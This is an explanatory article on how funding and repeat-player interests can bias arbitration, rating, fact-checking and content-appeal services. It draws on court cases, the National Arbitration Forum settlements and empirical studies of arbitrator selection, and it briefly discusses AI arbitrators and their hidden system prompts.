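# Funder conflicts of interest in AI arbitration and content-judging services

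## What these services are, who funds them and how money can reach a ruling

Arbitration is the settlement of a dispute by a private decision-maker whose ruling the parties have agreed to accept as binding. Credit ratings, fact-checks and appeals against the decisions of online platforms are loosely related to it. In each, an outsider rules on somebody else's affairs, and the ruling is worth having only if the outsider has no stake in it. The provider is the organisation that runs such a service, as distinct from the person or computer program that decides. Every provider depends on funding, which may come from an owner, an investor, a donor or a party who pays a fee. A funder conflict exists when the funder gains or loses by the rulings. Since 2025 some providers have let AI systems draft or give the rulings, which creates a new way for a funder's interest to affect them.

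People usually encounter arbitration through a standard contract they have accepted, such as one from a bank or phone company, with a clause that sends disputes to an arbitration provider instead of a court. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AAA Consumer Arbitration Rules, Forms & Fee Schedule*, a case begins when one side files a demand, a copy of the clause and a fee. The Association is a not-for-profit and, according to the National Consumer Law Center, the predominant provider in American consumer disputes. The arbitrator considers the file, may hold a hearing, and then issues a binding decision, called an award. Courts seldom reconsider the merits of the case. A lender with an award in its favour can ask a court to turn it into a judgment and then collect from the borrower's wages or bank account.

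The business pays nearly all the fees in an American Arbitration Association consumer case. The association's *Consumer Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures Administrative Fee Schedule* (2026) caps the fee for a consumer who brings a claim at $225. The business pays $375 for filing, $1,400 for case management, $500 if there is a hearing, and $300 an hour for the arbitrator's time. A case with a hearing and ten hours of the arbitrator's work costs the business $5,275, about 96 per cent of the total. If the business files the case, the consumer pays nothing. With narrow exceptions, the arbitrator cannot shift these costs to the loser, so each side pays the same whoever wins.

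A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower, usually a company or a government, is to repay. *The ABCs of Credit Ratings*, a bulletin from the US securities regulator, the SEC, gives a typical scale from AAA down to D, for default. Ratings of BBB and above are investment grade, and those of BB and below are speculative. A rating can hurt a company as much as an arbitration award would, even though the company has not agreed to be bound by it. Lenders charge more to companies with low ratings, and some loan contracts let them demand their money back if the rating falls below a set level. The company that sells the bond usually pays for the rating, an arrangement called issuer-pays.

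A fact-check is a published verdict on whether a public claim is true. It has no legal force, but it can damage a politician's or reporter's credibility, and a platform may respond by labeling a post or showing it to fewer people. Fact-checkers get their money from foundations, donors, news companies and sometimes the platforms.

Content appeals start when a platform has removed a post, restricted an account, or refused to take down something that a user reported. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets the user take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that these bodies' rulings are not binding; platform and user need only engage in good faith. Still, someone who makes a living through an account may care more about getting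 it back than about most sums an arbitrator could award. Users pay little or nothing. The platform pays all the fees if the user wins. Under *Service Fees*, the price list of ADR Center, a body certified in Italy, the platform pays the costs of the procedure and the user files for free.

The payer is often also a repeat player, a party that appears before the same provider many times, such as a bank or a social network. A consumer is normally a one-shot party, who expects to appear once. Unlike the one-shot party, the repeat player has future business to give or withhold, and it learns from each case how the provider and its arbitrators behave.

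### Four routes from money to a ruling

An invented dispute can illustrate all four routes. Ruth has a loan from Alder Finance, which wants $700 from her in late fees. Her bank records show that every payment left her account on the due date, and Alder's ledger shows that each one arrived three days later. The contract does not state which date counts, so an honest arbitrator could decide either way.

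Suppose an investment fund owns Alder and a large share of the provider. Nobody at the fund needs to have heard of Ruth. The fund picks the provider's directors, the directors hire the chief executive, and the chief executive knows that Alder's late fees and the provider's profits both benefit the fund. Minnesota's attorney general made a similar accusation against the National Arbitration Forum, a provider that handled consumer debts.

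Even without the fund, Alder would still be a customer. If it files 4,000 cases a year, the Association's rates of $2,000 a case in administrative fees before any hearing bring in $8 million. Ruth's case brings in its $2,000 whether she wins or loses, so this is not a bribe in any ordinary sense. But next year's $8 million may depend on how she and the others fare, because Alder can name another provider in its contracts. A fact-checker whose largest grant is up for renewal is in much the same position.

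Alder can also gain from choosing the decision-maker, even when the provider doesn't need its business. Say the provider sends both sides a list of ten arbitrators and lets each side strike four. Alder's lawyers have met all ten and know which four count a payment from the day it leaves the customer's bank, so they strike those four. Ruth has heard of none of the ten and strikes at random. Everyone left on the list holds the view that suits Alder, though they may all hold it honestly.

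The remaining way for money to reach a ruling is through the provider's rules. If the procedure treats a creditor's ledger as accurate until the customer disproves it, Ruth has almost lost before anyone opens her bank records. A funder with a seat on the committee that writes the procedure can get such a rule adopted, perhaps with a respectable argument about efficiency. Where an AI system drafts or gives the ruling, the rule can be left out of the published procedure and put in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a language model before it receives any case.

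### What a language model changes

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a case file and a request for a ruling, it writes the ruling a few letters or a word at a time, based on the file, its instructions and what its training has made likely. The input in every case includes the system prompt, which the parties ordinarily do not see. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator*, a law firm's guide, describes how the Association's tool for construction disputes already uses structured prompts to draft an award for a human to review. Operators also replace one model version with another from time to time. Two versions may decide the same file differently, so a provider that updates its software may in effect have appointed a new arbitrator.

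Human arbitrators also make mistakes, but their mistakes largely differ from one arbitrator to the next. If arbitrators working separately decided 10,000 disputes like Ruth's, under a contract that does settle the question, and misread the contract 5 per cent of the time, about 500 awards would be wrong. Chance would seldom move that total by more than 50 in either direction. If one model decided all 10,000, and there was a 5 per cent chance that it had the misreading built in, the expected number of wrong awards would still be 500, but the actual number would be either none or 10,000.

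Real cases are less clear-cut. The same model can answer the same file differently on two runs, and arbitrators who trained together share some of their errors. But models do tend to be more consistent than human arbitrators, and the people who sell AI judging present this as a virtue. In The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* (2026), the founder of Objection, an AI tribunal for disputed news reports, cites a University of Chicago experiment in which a model relied on precedent in 99 per cent of its decisions, against 61 per cent for human judges. The two scholars who ran the experiment did not conclude that the model was the better judge, and wrote that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome.

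Influencing an AI arbitrator is attractive to a funder because adding a sentence to its system prompt takes a minute and applies to every later case. Shifting the views of several hundred human arbitrators would take years and leave witnesses.

### Why a conflict matters when no ruling is provably wrong

Ruth may lose and never be able to show that the award was wrong, because the contract left the point open. A small bias is most likely to change the result in close cases, and a reader of the award will find only a reasonable argument for the side that won. American courts faced this problem with judges long ago and stopped requiring proof of actual bias.

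The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). During Prohibition, the mayor of North College Hill, an Ohio village of 1,104 people, tried liquor cases without a jury. The cases came from all over a county of more than half a million people. He convicted Tumey of possessing liquor and fined him $100. The mayor received $12 in costs for the case, which he would not have received if he had acquitted Tumey. In about seven months, he made $696.35 from such costs on top of his salary. The village kept part of the fines. When a majority of its voters petitioned against the ordinance behind the "Liquor Court", the mayor answered that he would carry it on if the village needed the money.

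Ohio's lawyers replied that the evidence plainly showed Tumey's guilt and that the fine was the lowest the law allowed. Chief Justice Taft's opinion rejected this argument because Tumey had a right to an impartial judge whatever the evidence. Taft granted that $12 would doubtless not sway some mayors, but the test was whether the procedure offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge". Ohio's procedure did, through both the mayor's personal financial interest and the village's finances.

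The second temptation is enough on its own. In Ward v. Monroeville (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a conviction by another Ohio mayor, who had taken nothing for himself. The fines went into the town's budget, for which he was responsible. That is closer to modern arbitration, where the arbitrator earns a flat hourly rate and the provider that supplies the work depends on the lender's cases.

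In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the money came from a party. A West Virginia jury had awarded Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million against Massey. Before the appeal, the state held an election for its highest court, and Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent $3 million to help the lawyer Brent Benjamin unseat a sitting justice, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won by fewer than 50,000 votes, refused three times to step aside from the case, and twice joined a 3-to-2 majority that overturned the verdict.

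The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the judge should have stepped aside, because Blankenship had come close to choosing "the judge in his own cause". It did not find that the judge was biased, or question his report that he had searched his motives and found nothing improper. Because nobody else can check such a report, the Court based its rule on facts that outsiders can see: how large the spending was compared with everyone else's, what effect it seemed to have on the election, and whether the case was already pending or imminent when the money was spent.

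Neither decision governs Alder's arbitrator directly, because the constitutional guarantee of due process restrains governments, not private companies. A stronger objection to the comparison is that Ruth consented when she signed the loan, whereas Justice Kennedy's opinion in *Caperton* condemned a party's choosing the judge "without the consent of the other parties". How much weight her consent deserves depends on what alternatives she had. Alder wrote the clause, and if every lender in town uses one like it, her consent shows only that she wanted a loan.

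Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, raised a different worry, that a mere probability of bias is too vague a standard for judges to apply. The majority could answer that its facts were extreme. Private services cannot say the same, since a party normally pays them. A test that rejected every provider with a paying customer would leave no providers to choose from.

### Somebody has to pay

The strongest argument for the services as they are is that arbitrators, rating analysts and fact-checkers all need a salary, and whoever supplies it will want something. The SEC notes that rating agencies that charge investors instead of issuers also have a conflict, since investors may prefer a high or low grade depending on what they hold. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, compared issuer-pays ratings with investor-paid and government-sponsored ones and concluded that issuer-pays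 gives the market a stronger and less biased signal. Public money also creates conflicts, because governments borrow, appear in disputes and dislike some of their press coverage.

If every source of money carries some interest, it is more useful to compare payment arrangements, whose details can matter more than the source. Taft's opinion in *Tumey* describes an English statute of 1388 that gave justices of the peace four shillings a day from a fund made up of fines. This resembled the Ohio system, except that a prosecutor who failed had to pay a fine, just as a defendant who lost did, so the fund gained either way and the justice had no reason to favour a conviction. Under a similar EU rule today, platforms may pay the fees of content-appeal bodies, but the pay of the people who decide must not depend on the outcome.

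Splitting the fee equally would leave Ruth worse off than having Alder pay. Her half of the ten-hour case above would be $2,750, which would not be worth spending to contest $700. She is harmed by Alder's ability to take its next 4,000 cases elsewhere, and changing who pays the fee would not prevent that.

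## When an owner of the arbitration provider is also a party

In Ruth's invented dispute, one fund owned both the lender and a large share of the arbitration provider. In July 2009 Lori Swanson, Minnesota's attorney general, accused the National Arbitration Forum of hiding a similar arrangement. The Forum, a for-profit company, was then the largest American provider of arbitration for consumer debts and claimed that "hundreds of millions" of contracts named it. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Complaint* draws heavily on the Forum's own e-mails, contracts and sales material. The company denied wrongdoing and settled within days, so Swanson's account of those documents never went to trial.

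### One investor, two companies

Accretive, a group of New York private equity funds under J. Michael Cline, approached the Forum in June 2006. In August it proposed to buy 40 per cent of the business and appoint two directors, and it offered to help find customers. It planned for arbitration to take over at least half of the debt cases that lenders in established markets, such as credit cards, were taking to court.

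Accretive was also buying into debt collection through Mann Bracken, a law firm that filed claims at the Forum for banks and debt buyers. Michael Kelly, then the Forum's chief operating officer, saw the problem. In an e-mail that November, he asked Accretive to invest through a new fund, with no public information connecting the two, and to keep a lasting barrier between Mann Bracken and the Forum. He also wanted a plan for undoing the deal if "shared ownership becomes an acute issue". Swanson read this as a plan to conceal the investor. The e-mail partly supports a more charitable reading, since Kelly also refused to give the investors control over budgets and staff. But if the barrier had been effective, there would have been little reason to hide the investor.

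The Forum then reorganised. Its original company, National Arbitration Forum, Inc., kept full ownership of a company that engaged the arbitrators. Marketing, billing, staff and computer systems went to a new company called Forthright. A spokesperson said in American Banker's *National Arbitration Forum To Cease Hearing Card Disputes* that all but five of the Forum's former employees had moved to Forthright. In June 2007, funds that Cline had set up under the name Agora paid $42 million for 40 per cent of Forthright. The original company held 58.3 per cent.

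Accretive's funds therefore owned no part of the company that engaged the arbitrators, but they shared in its income. That company paid Forthright a seven-figure sum every month, plus a "success fee" tied to revenue. One of Accretive's principals put Forthright's share at 95 per cent of the revenue left after paying the arbitrators.

Accretive also set up a collection agency called Axiant. It acquired the collection operations of three law firms, Mann Bracken, Wolpoff & Abramson and Eskanos & Adler, which merged under the Mann Bracken name. Legal restrictions generally keep outsiders from buying law firms, so Axiant took over only the collection business and the lawyers went on filing claims. Accretive's funds owned 68.7 per cent of Axiant, and people connected with the law firms owned the rest.

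The Forum's investor was not itself a party to the cases. The claims belonged to banks and debt buyers, and the investor owned the agency that worked with their lawyers. Two of those law firms, Mann Bracken and Wolpoff & Abramson, filed over 125,000 of the Forum's 214,000 consumer collection claims in 2006, or 58 per cent. That was the year before Agora invested, so the figure can't show any effect of the shared ownership.

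Cline and a colleague took two of the five seats on Forthright's board. They left in April 2008, around the time a reporter began asking about the connection, but the Minnesota Attorney General alleged that they stayed involved. A planning document from spring 2009 lists introducing Forthright to Axiant's executives as one of Accretive's priorities for Forthright. That suggests the two managements had not been close until then, but Kelly's barrier should have prevented this kind of contact. The same document tracks arbitration claims from Chase, which had fallen from 5,000 a month to 3,000 after the bank cut the work it gave Mann Bracken.

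### What the Forum told consumers and what it told creditors

On its website, the Forum called itself "independent and neutral", denied any affiliation with a party and compared its staff to court clerks. It also told the public that its only income came from fees for its services. In August 2007, less than seven weeks after the Agora deal, a managing director told the Federal Trade Commission that the Forum was far from being aligned with lenders. When a reporter asked in 2008 whether Accretive, LLC had a stake in Forthright, Forthright's marketing director suggested answering no, which was literally true because the Agora funds held the stake. The eventual reply described passive minority investors, mostly wealthy individuals and university endowments, but left out the board seats.

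The Forum's salespeople took a different approach with creditors. Some worked under a "Vice President of Clause Placement" and earned commissions for persuading companies to name the Forum in their contracts. One presentation included a remark from customer service staff that customers "ask you to explain what Arbitration is then basically hand you the money". Forum staff also drafted a claim form for a collection law firm and gave a retailer's finance company the contact details of Mann Bracken and Wolpoff & Abramson.

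None of this proves that an arbitrator decided a case wrongly, and there is nothing sinister in selling lenders a cheaper way to collect undisputed debts. But courts do not market themselves to banks as a way to improve recoveries.

### The settlements

Swanson sued on July 14, 2009, under Minnesota's laws on consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and false advertising. All three claims concerned what the Forum had told the public, so she did not need to show that any award was wrong. They settled three days later. The Forum agreed to stop administering consumer arbitrations from July 24 but could continue with internet domain disputes, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's client notice, *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009).

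According to the Star Tribune's *State gets arbitrator to halt its work* (2009), the Forum admitted nothing. Kelly, by then Forthright's chief executive, blamed legal costs, the economy and uncertainty about future legislation for the halt. He said nothing in the complaint alleged unfair arbitrations. That was true of its three legal claims, but Swanson said employees had told investigators about instructions to withhold evidence helpful to consumers.

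San Francisco's city attorney, Dennis Herrera, had sued the Forum in March 2008, accusing it of running an "arbitration mill". According to his figures, summarised in the Federalist Society's *National Arbitration Forum Settlement with Minnesota Attorney General* (2009), consumers won fewer than 0.2 per cent of the Forum's California hearings between January 2003 and March 2007, and none when a business had brought the claim. The Forum denied his allegations, and that suit also ended without a trial. Bank of America's credit card unit, which denied wrongdoing, agreed not to use the Forum for five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BofA credit-card unit settles lawsuit over collection practices* (2011). The San Francisco City Attorney's *Settlements tackle predatory financial schemes of Money Mart and National Arbitration Forum* (2011) announced that the Forum would pay the city $1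 million and never again arbitrate debt collection cases in California.

Consumers also brought a class action. According to *National Arbitration Forum*, by the consumers' lawyers at Keller Rohrback, the Forum and its affiliates agreed in August 2011 to drop pending arbitrations worth about $1 billion and to stop collecting on awards worth an estimated $3.8 billion. They also stipulated to certain facts about their financial relationships. The shared ownership is well documented, but that doesn't establish whether it changed any awards.

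### Why a 94 per cent win rate settles so little

Public Citizen, a consumer group, examined about 19,000 of the Forum's California cases and reported that consumers lost 94 per cent of them. The Forum's answer, reported in American Banker's *Minnesota Files Lawsuit Against Arbitration Company*, was that lenders won 93.8 per cent of debt cases in arbitration but over 96 per cent in court.

Interpreting either number requires the base rate, which is how often lenders would win the same kind of case before a neutral decision-maker. That rate is probably high. Congressional staff reviewed hundreds of the Forum's files for the House Oversight Committee's *Arbitration Abuse* (2009) and found that virtually all of the Forum's "consumer arbitrations" were creditors' attempts to collect debts. Many people who receive such a claim owe the money, and most never reply.

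The best comparison with the courts comes from the Searle Civil Justice Institute's *Creditor Claims in Arbitration and in Court*, which covers debt cases that the American Arbitration Association handled before suspending most such work in July 2009. Creditors won at least something in 86.2 per cent of the individually filed cases that reached an award, and in 97.1 per cent of those in a bulk programme for one debt buyer. In court, they did so in 98.4 to 100 per cent of judgments. Drahozal and Zyontz (2011), in *Creditor Claims in Arbitration and In Court*, attributed the gap between business and consumer claimants to businesses bringing different types of claims and their opponents failing to appear more often.

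These figures show that a high win rate does not prove bias. But the Searle Civil Justice Institute did not study the Forum's cases, so the figures can't show that the Forum was unbiased. The institute drew its court sample from suits in Oklahoma and Virginia and from federal student loan suits, and it acknowledged that cases were not randomly assigned to court or arbitration.

The Forum's argument that consumers did no worse than in court fails for a different reason. Suppose a court receives 1,000 debt claims. The lender wins 940 because the borrower never replies, and a neutral judge finds for the lender in half of the other 60. The lender wins 970 cases, or 97 per cent. Now suppose an arbitration provider also receives 1,000 claims, but 200 borrowers fight, and the arbitrators side with the lender in three-quarters of those cases. The lender wins 800 uncontested cases and 150 contested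 ones, or 95 per cent in total. The provider can truthfully advertise that lenders win less often there than in court, although a borrower who fights is half as likely to win.

Court results are a doubtful standard for judging arbitration. In *"Arbitration" or "Arbitrary"*, his testimony to Congress, the consumer lawyer Bland (2009) argued that a properly run court makes a creditor produce evidence of the debt even when the borrower does not reply, and that the Forum's arbitrators accepted claims without any. A House Oversight Committee report (2012) defended mandatory arbitration partly on the ground that consumers' results in court were "abysmal". If both are right, matching the courts is a low standard. Counts of consumer wins also differ. For the same state and the same 51 months, Public Citizen found that consumers prevailed in 4 per cent of cases, while San Francisco alleged less than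 0.2 per cent, presumably because they counted different outcomes.

The cleanest test would give the same contested files to the Forum's arbitrators and to others with no stake in the Forum's business. The difference between their rulings would measure slant, which is how far a decision-maker's rulings depart from those it would give with no incentive to please anyone. This test would not separate the owner's influence from that of the fees, but one could do that by comparing contested cases before and after June 2007. If the win rate of Mann Bracken's clients had risen from 60 to 70 per cent while that of other creditors rose from 60 to 62, the extra eight points would suggest that the new owner had influenced rulings, unless the firm had also begun filing stronger cases. If both rates had stayed at 60, the new owner would appear to have had no effect, but the arbitrators might still have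 favoured every creditor throughout. Swanson's complaint contains no win rates.

### Arbitrators who own part of their provider

A milder conflict arises when arbitrators own shares in their provider and one of the parties is a regular customer. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered this in Monster Energy v. City Beverages (2019). Monster, a drinks company, had ended its contract with City Beverages, a distributor that traded as Olympic Eagle. The contract specified arbitration through JAMS, a large private provider, and the two sides chose a retired judge from its list. He ruled for Monster and ordered Olympic Eagle to pay $3 million towards Monster's legal fees.

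The arbitrator had disclosed that he, like every JAMS arbitrator, had an economic interest in the firm's overall success, and that he had ruled against Monster in an earlier case. He had not disclosed that he co-owned JAMS and had a right to part of the profits from all its cases, including those he did not hear. He also had not disclosed how much business Monster brought to JAMS, which had administered 97 arbitrations for the company in five years.

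Federal law allows a court to set aside an award for "evident partiality". By two votes to one, the judges did so here without finding that the arbitrator had actually favoured Monster. Under the majority's test, a court must set aside an award if the arbitrator had a substantial undisclosed interest in the provider and the provider did more than trivial business with a party. Judge Michelle Friedland dissented. She thought learning of the ownership interest would have added little to what Olympic Eagle already knew, because any arbitrator, owner or not, has a reason to keep repeat customers happy. She also worried that the ruling would let losing parties reopen many awards that were supposed to be final.

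Her first point has some force. If each Monster case left JAMS a profit of $5,000, and 100 arbitrators owned the firm equally, Monster's business was worth about $970 a year to each of them. A retired judge might care more about whether Monster's lawyers chose him again. But the mayor's $12 in *Tumey* was also a small sum. The majority's rule gives a party like Olympic Eagle information. That might have led Olympic Eagle to choose another name from the list, but the contract would still have sent it to JAMS.

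### What an owner has that a customer lacks

A provider that depends on fees has only an indirect interest in a creditor's win. An investor who owns both the provider and the collector also profits from the win itself. Suppose a creditor paid the Forum $100 to file a claim for $5,000, and Axiant kept a quarter of whatever it collected. Agora's stake in Forthright would entitle it to at most $38 of the fee, whoever won. If the creditor won and Axiant collected the full debt, Accretive's share of Axiant's commission would be about $859. Even if Axiant collected the full debt on only one award in ten, Accretive's share would average about $86 per award, more than twice Agora's share of the fee. Moody's, the rating agency, faces a similar conflict when its large shareholders also own companies that it rates.

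An owner also has a say in how the provider operates. The Forum argued that no minority investor had any influence over the arbitration process, and the board discussions that Swanson cited do not show one intervening in a case. They concern sales, recruitment and how to get arbitrators to process more large batches of claims. But the speed at which arbitrators work can affect their rulings. Public Citizen had already found that the Forum's busiest arbitrators handled as many as 68 cases in a day, about one every seven minutes. An arbitrator working at that speed is unlikely to notice that a borrower's bank records contradict the lender's ledger, so the lender benefits even if nobody tells the arbitrator how to rule.

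## How repeat players choose arbitrators and arbitration providers

A company can affect who decides its cases without owning part of the arbitration provider. The company that writes the contract usually chooses the provider, and many providers let both sides help choose the arbitrator. In the invented dispute between Ruth and Alder Finance, Alder's lawyers knew which four of the ten arbitrators to strike, while Ruth had to guess. The best measurements of how much this knowledge helps come from American investors' disputes with their financial advisers.

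### Striking names from a random list

Almost all American brokerage contracts send disputes to arbitration at FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. Panels generally have one arbitrator for small claims and three for claims above $100,000, and FINRA's software draws ten names at random for each seat. Under a 2007 rule, each side could strike up to four of the ten and ranked the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking got the seat. Arbitrators earn $300 for a hearing of up to four hours, but only if the parties select them.

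*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) covers about 5,000 of these cases from 1998 to 2019. The median investor claimed $240,000, and the average award was 53 per cent of the claim. The researchers estimated how generous each arbitrator was compared with others who sat in the same place at the same time, adjusting for the allegations, the product, the size of the claim and the adviser's record. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry (roughly, harsher on investors than five out of six colleagues) awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim.

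One of the study's headline figures overstates the arbitrator's influence on awards. Facts about the case explained 19 per cent of the variation in awards, and adding the arbitrator's identity raised this to 55 per cent. But many arbitrators had decided only a few cases, so the model attributed some chance variation to the arbitrators. When the researchers randomly shuffled the arbitrators among the cases, the model still explained 37 per cent, so about half of the increase was noise. The 14-point figure already allows for this.

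For 536 cases, the researchers also had the complete lists of candidates, so they could compare the arbitrators chosen with those passed over in the same case. Among arbitrators with at least five awards on record, those who gave below-average awards were about 50 per cent more likely to get the case than those who gave above-average ones. If investors had known as much as the firms, they would have struck the arbitrators who gave the lowest awards as often as the firms struck those who gave the highest, and giving low awards would have brought no extra work. Across all the cases, most of which lack complete lists, the effect is smaller, with one standard deviation of friendliness to the industry associated with 8.5 per cent more cases.

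Comparing arbitrators on the same list largely addresses the possibility that the harsher ones had skills suited to cases that deserve low awards, because everyone on a list was available for the same dispute. The 2007 rule provides a further check, because each side could previously strike as many names as it liked. If the firms' advantage came from striking, the limit of four strikes should have reduced it, and the advantage fell by more than half.

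Investors can get some of the same knowledge by hiring a lawyer who specializes in investor claims. Those who did got arbitrators whose awards typically ran about eight points higher than those of the arbitrators who heard investors without a lawyer. In principle an investor could do the research alone, since FINRA sends each party a report with every listed arbitrator's earlier case numbers, but few people will read dozens of old awards to decide which four names to cross out. Brokerage firms reportedly keep internal "strike lists" for this purpose.

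### How competition for work moves the whole pool

The analysis so far assumes that arbitrators have fixed habits, which the firms know and the investors don't. But arbitrators can work out who is striking them and may adjust their awards in response. If all of them shifted their awards ten points towards the industry, the differences between them would stay the same, so comparing arbitrators would not reveal the shift. To estimate it, Egan and colleagues modelled what an arbitrator stands to gain.

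In the model, each arbitrator believes that some share *b* of the claim would be a fair award, and settles on a share *a* that she will actually give. Firms can predict *a*, and investors can't. In slightly simplified notation, her expected benefit when her name appears on a list is

P(a) × (F − c × |b − a|)

Here P(a) is her chance of getting the case if she is known for awarding *a*, F is her fee, and c is the dollar value of her discomfort for each percentage point by which the award departs from what she thinks is fair. The study puts F at $1,200 for a typical four-day case and c at $100. The discomfort term is inside the brackets because she feels it only if she gets the case.

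The firm strikes the four most generous names and the investor strikes at random, so P falls as *a* rises. Her best choice is then to go below her idea of a fair award by

b − a = F/c − P(a)/|P′(a)|

where P′(a) is the rate at which her chance of selection changes with her award. If the right-hand side is negative, she simply awards what she thinks fair. The first term is $1,200 divided by $100, or 12 points, which is the most she would ever give up, because beyond that her conscience would cost her more than the fee. The second term holds her back. It is large when a slightly lower award would do little to improve her chances. The gap b − a is her slant, and the researchers estimate that it averages about 3.5 points.

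If arbitrators cared only about money, c would be zero and nothing would stop them from lowering their awards to win cases. The most generous arbitrator on any list would never be chosen, so she would undercut the others, they would undercut her, and all of them would end up giving the lowest possible award. Economists have treated such agreement among arbitrators as a sign of a fair system in union disputes, where both sides know the arbitrators well. But when only one side is informed, arbitrators can agree because they are all trying to please that side.

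Egan and colleagues combine the two effects and estimate that the average award would rise from 53 to 61 per cent of the claim if neither party helped choose the arbitrator. About 4.5 of the eight points come from the firms' skill in striking names and 3.5 from slant across the whole pool of arbitrators, which the researchers round to 60 and 40 per cent. They estimate that the average investor loses $60,000. Some very large claims raise that average, and eight points of the median claim would be $19,200.

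These estimates depend on the model, which takes the arbitrators' own sense of fairness as the neutral standard, although roughly 40 per cent of them had worked in the securities industry. Arbitrators who had themselves been the subject of customer complaints tended to give lower awards, and those the industry had fired tended to give higher ones. The researchers also set the weight arbitrators give to fairness so that the model would reproduce a rise of about five points in awards after the 2007 rule. If something else contributed to that rise, such as a different mix of claims after the financial crisis, the model overstates how much fees influence arbitrators. The researchers reached similar conclusions when they raised or lowered the weight of fees relative to fairness by half.

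The slant can arise without anyone being cynical. Seru points out in *Tipping the scales* that arbitrators may lean towards the industry to get work, or those who already lean that way may get more of the work and come to dominate the pool. An honest arbitrator with generous views who waits years for a second case may well give up arbitrating. Investors face the same slanted pool in either case.

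Even an investor whose lawyer knows every arbitrator's record cannot escape the slant in the arbitrator pool. The lawyer can strike arbitrators as skilfully as the firm does, but only from a pool that thousands of other cases have already shaped. Arbitrators have no reason to fear that lawyer's strikes in particular, since almost no investors they meet have such a lawyer. If all investors were informed, the slant would disappear. Each investor who hires a specialist therefore helps the others slightly, but has no reason to consider that benefit when deciding whether to pay for one. In *Arbitration Nation* (2019), the law professors Andrea Cann Chandrasekher and David Horton propose a bounty for winning in arbitration, meant to attract skilled lawyers for consumers. On this model, the bounty would also help people who never hire such a lawyer.

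### Why higher pay can lower awards

FINRA has considered proposals to pay arbitrators more to get better rulings, but in the model higher pay backfires. Suppose an arbitrator thinks 60 per cent of the claim is fair. She has a 10 per cent chance of getting a case if she is known for awarding 60 per cent, and a 13 per cent chance if she is known for awarding 56. At a fee of $1,200, awarding 60 is worth $120 to her on average. Awarding 56 bothers her as much as losing $400, so a case is worth only $800 to her, or $104 on average, and at this fee she stays at 60.

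If the fee doubles to $2,400, awarding 60 is worth $240 to the arbitrator. Awarding 56 leaves her $2,000 after the same $400 cost of departing from what she thinks is fair, and a 13 per cent chance of being chosen makes that worth $260, so she moves down to 56. Her idea of fairness hasn't changed, but the firms decide who is chosen, and being chosen now pays more.

The result reverses when investors know the arbitrators as well as the firms do. Each side then strikes the arbitrators least favourable to it, and those in the middle of the range get the work. Investors will often strike an arbitrator who thinks 50 per cent is fair on a roster where 60 is typical. If moving up to 54 raises her chance of selection from 10 to 13 per cent, the calculation is the same as before, and doubling the fee makes her move up. Higher pay draws arbitrators at both ends towards the middle, as its proponents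 expect.

Egan and colleagues estimate that doubling the fee in the existing system would cut the average award by six points, or about $45,000, and that cutting the fee by a quarter would raise it by about one point. Letting each side strike six names out of ten instead of four would also lower the average award by six points, though if investors were informed it would move awards towards the median. Lengthening the list from ten to 15 while keeping four strikes would raise the average by 3.7 points, because a generous arbitrator would be less likely to be among the four most generous on the list. In 2017 FINRA made both changes for public arbitrators, meaning those without recent ties to the industry. In the model, the two changes together lower the average award by 0.7 points.

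These predictions come from equations, and nobody has tested them by doubling FINRA's fees. The direction of the effect follows from who is informed, though, not from the exact numbers.

The industry objects that a system friendlier to investors would attract frivolous claims from people hoping to draw a generous arbitrator. According to the same study, a claim with little merit is worth about $2,150 to the claimant under the present system, which leaves little reason to file one after costs.

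### Do repeat players win because of the arbitrators?

Outside the securities industry, researchers seldom see the lists of arbitrators that the parties received, so they compare case results. An early study, *Is There a Bias in Arbitration of Nonunion Employment Disputes* (Bingham 1995), found that employees recovered a larger share of what they claimed than employers did, which went against the theory that arbitrators favour the side with more money to pay them.

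Two years later the same scholar, who now publishes as Lisa Blomgren Amsler, examined 270 awards from 1993 and 1994. *Employment Arbitration* (Amsler 1997) compared employers who appeared more than once in the sample with those who appeared once. Repeat employers won more often and paid less when they lost. Employees who beat a repeat employer recovered 11 per cent of what they claimed, against 48 per cent for those who beat a one-shot employer.

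Later work used larger samples and statistical controls. *Empirically Investigating the Source of the Repeat Player Effect in Consumer Arbitration*, a preliminary draft by Chandrasekher and Horton (2019), summarises a 2011 study in which Alexander Colvin analysed 1,213 employment awards from the American Arbitration Association. Facing a repeat employer cut an employee's odds of winning by about 49 per cent. Because odds are the ratio of wins to losses, an employee with a one-in-five chance against a one-shot employer would have about a one-in-nine chance against a repeat one. When the employer had appeared before the same arbitrator more than once, the odds fell by a further 40 per cent.

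Horton and Chandrasekher's *After the Revolution* (2015) studied 4,839 consumer disputes at the American Arbitration Association and found an advantage for companies that arbitrate very often. The law blog Consumer Finance Monitor questioned the finding in *New empirical study of AAA arbitrations is a study in contradictions* (2015), noting that earlier researchers, including the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had not found such an effect.

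The 2019 draft examined the source of the advantage using a larger set of the Association's cases, filed between 2010 and 2016. Consumers won 33 per cent of the 4,570 cases that ended in an award. The 14 companies that appeared more than 100 times accounted for 37 per cent of all disputes. After allowing for claim size, hearing type and other factors, a consumer's chance of winning was 21 percentage points lower against one of these 14 than against a one-shot company. Repeat players that appeared less often did no better than one-shot companies.

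Chandrasekher and Horton then asked whether companies improve with practice. They numbered each company's appearances and checked whether its results changed from one case to the next, such as from the 100th to the 101st. After they controlled for the company's identity, practice made no difference. They concluded that these companies probably win because of lasting traits, such as more money or better lawyers, rather than what they learn in arbitration.

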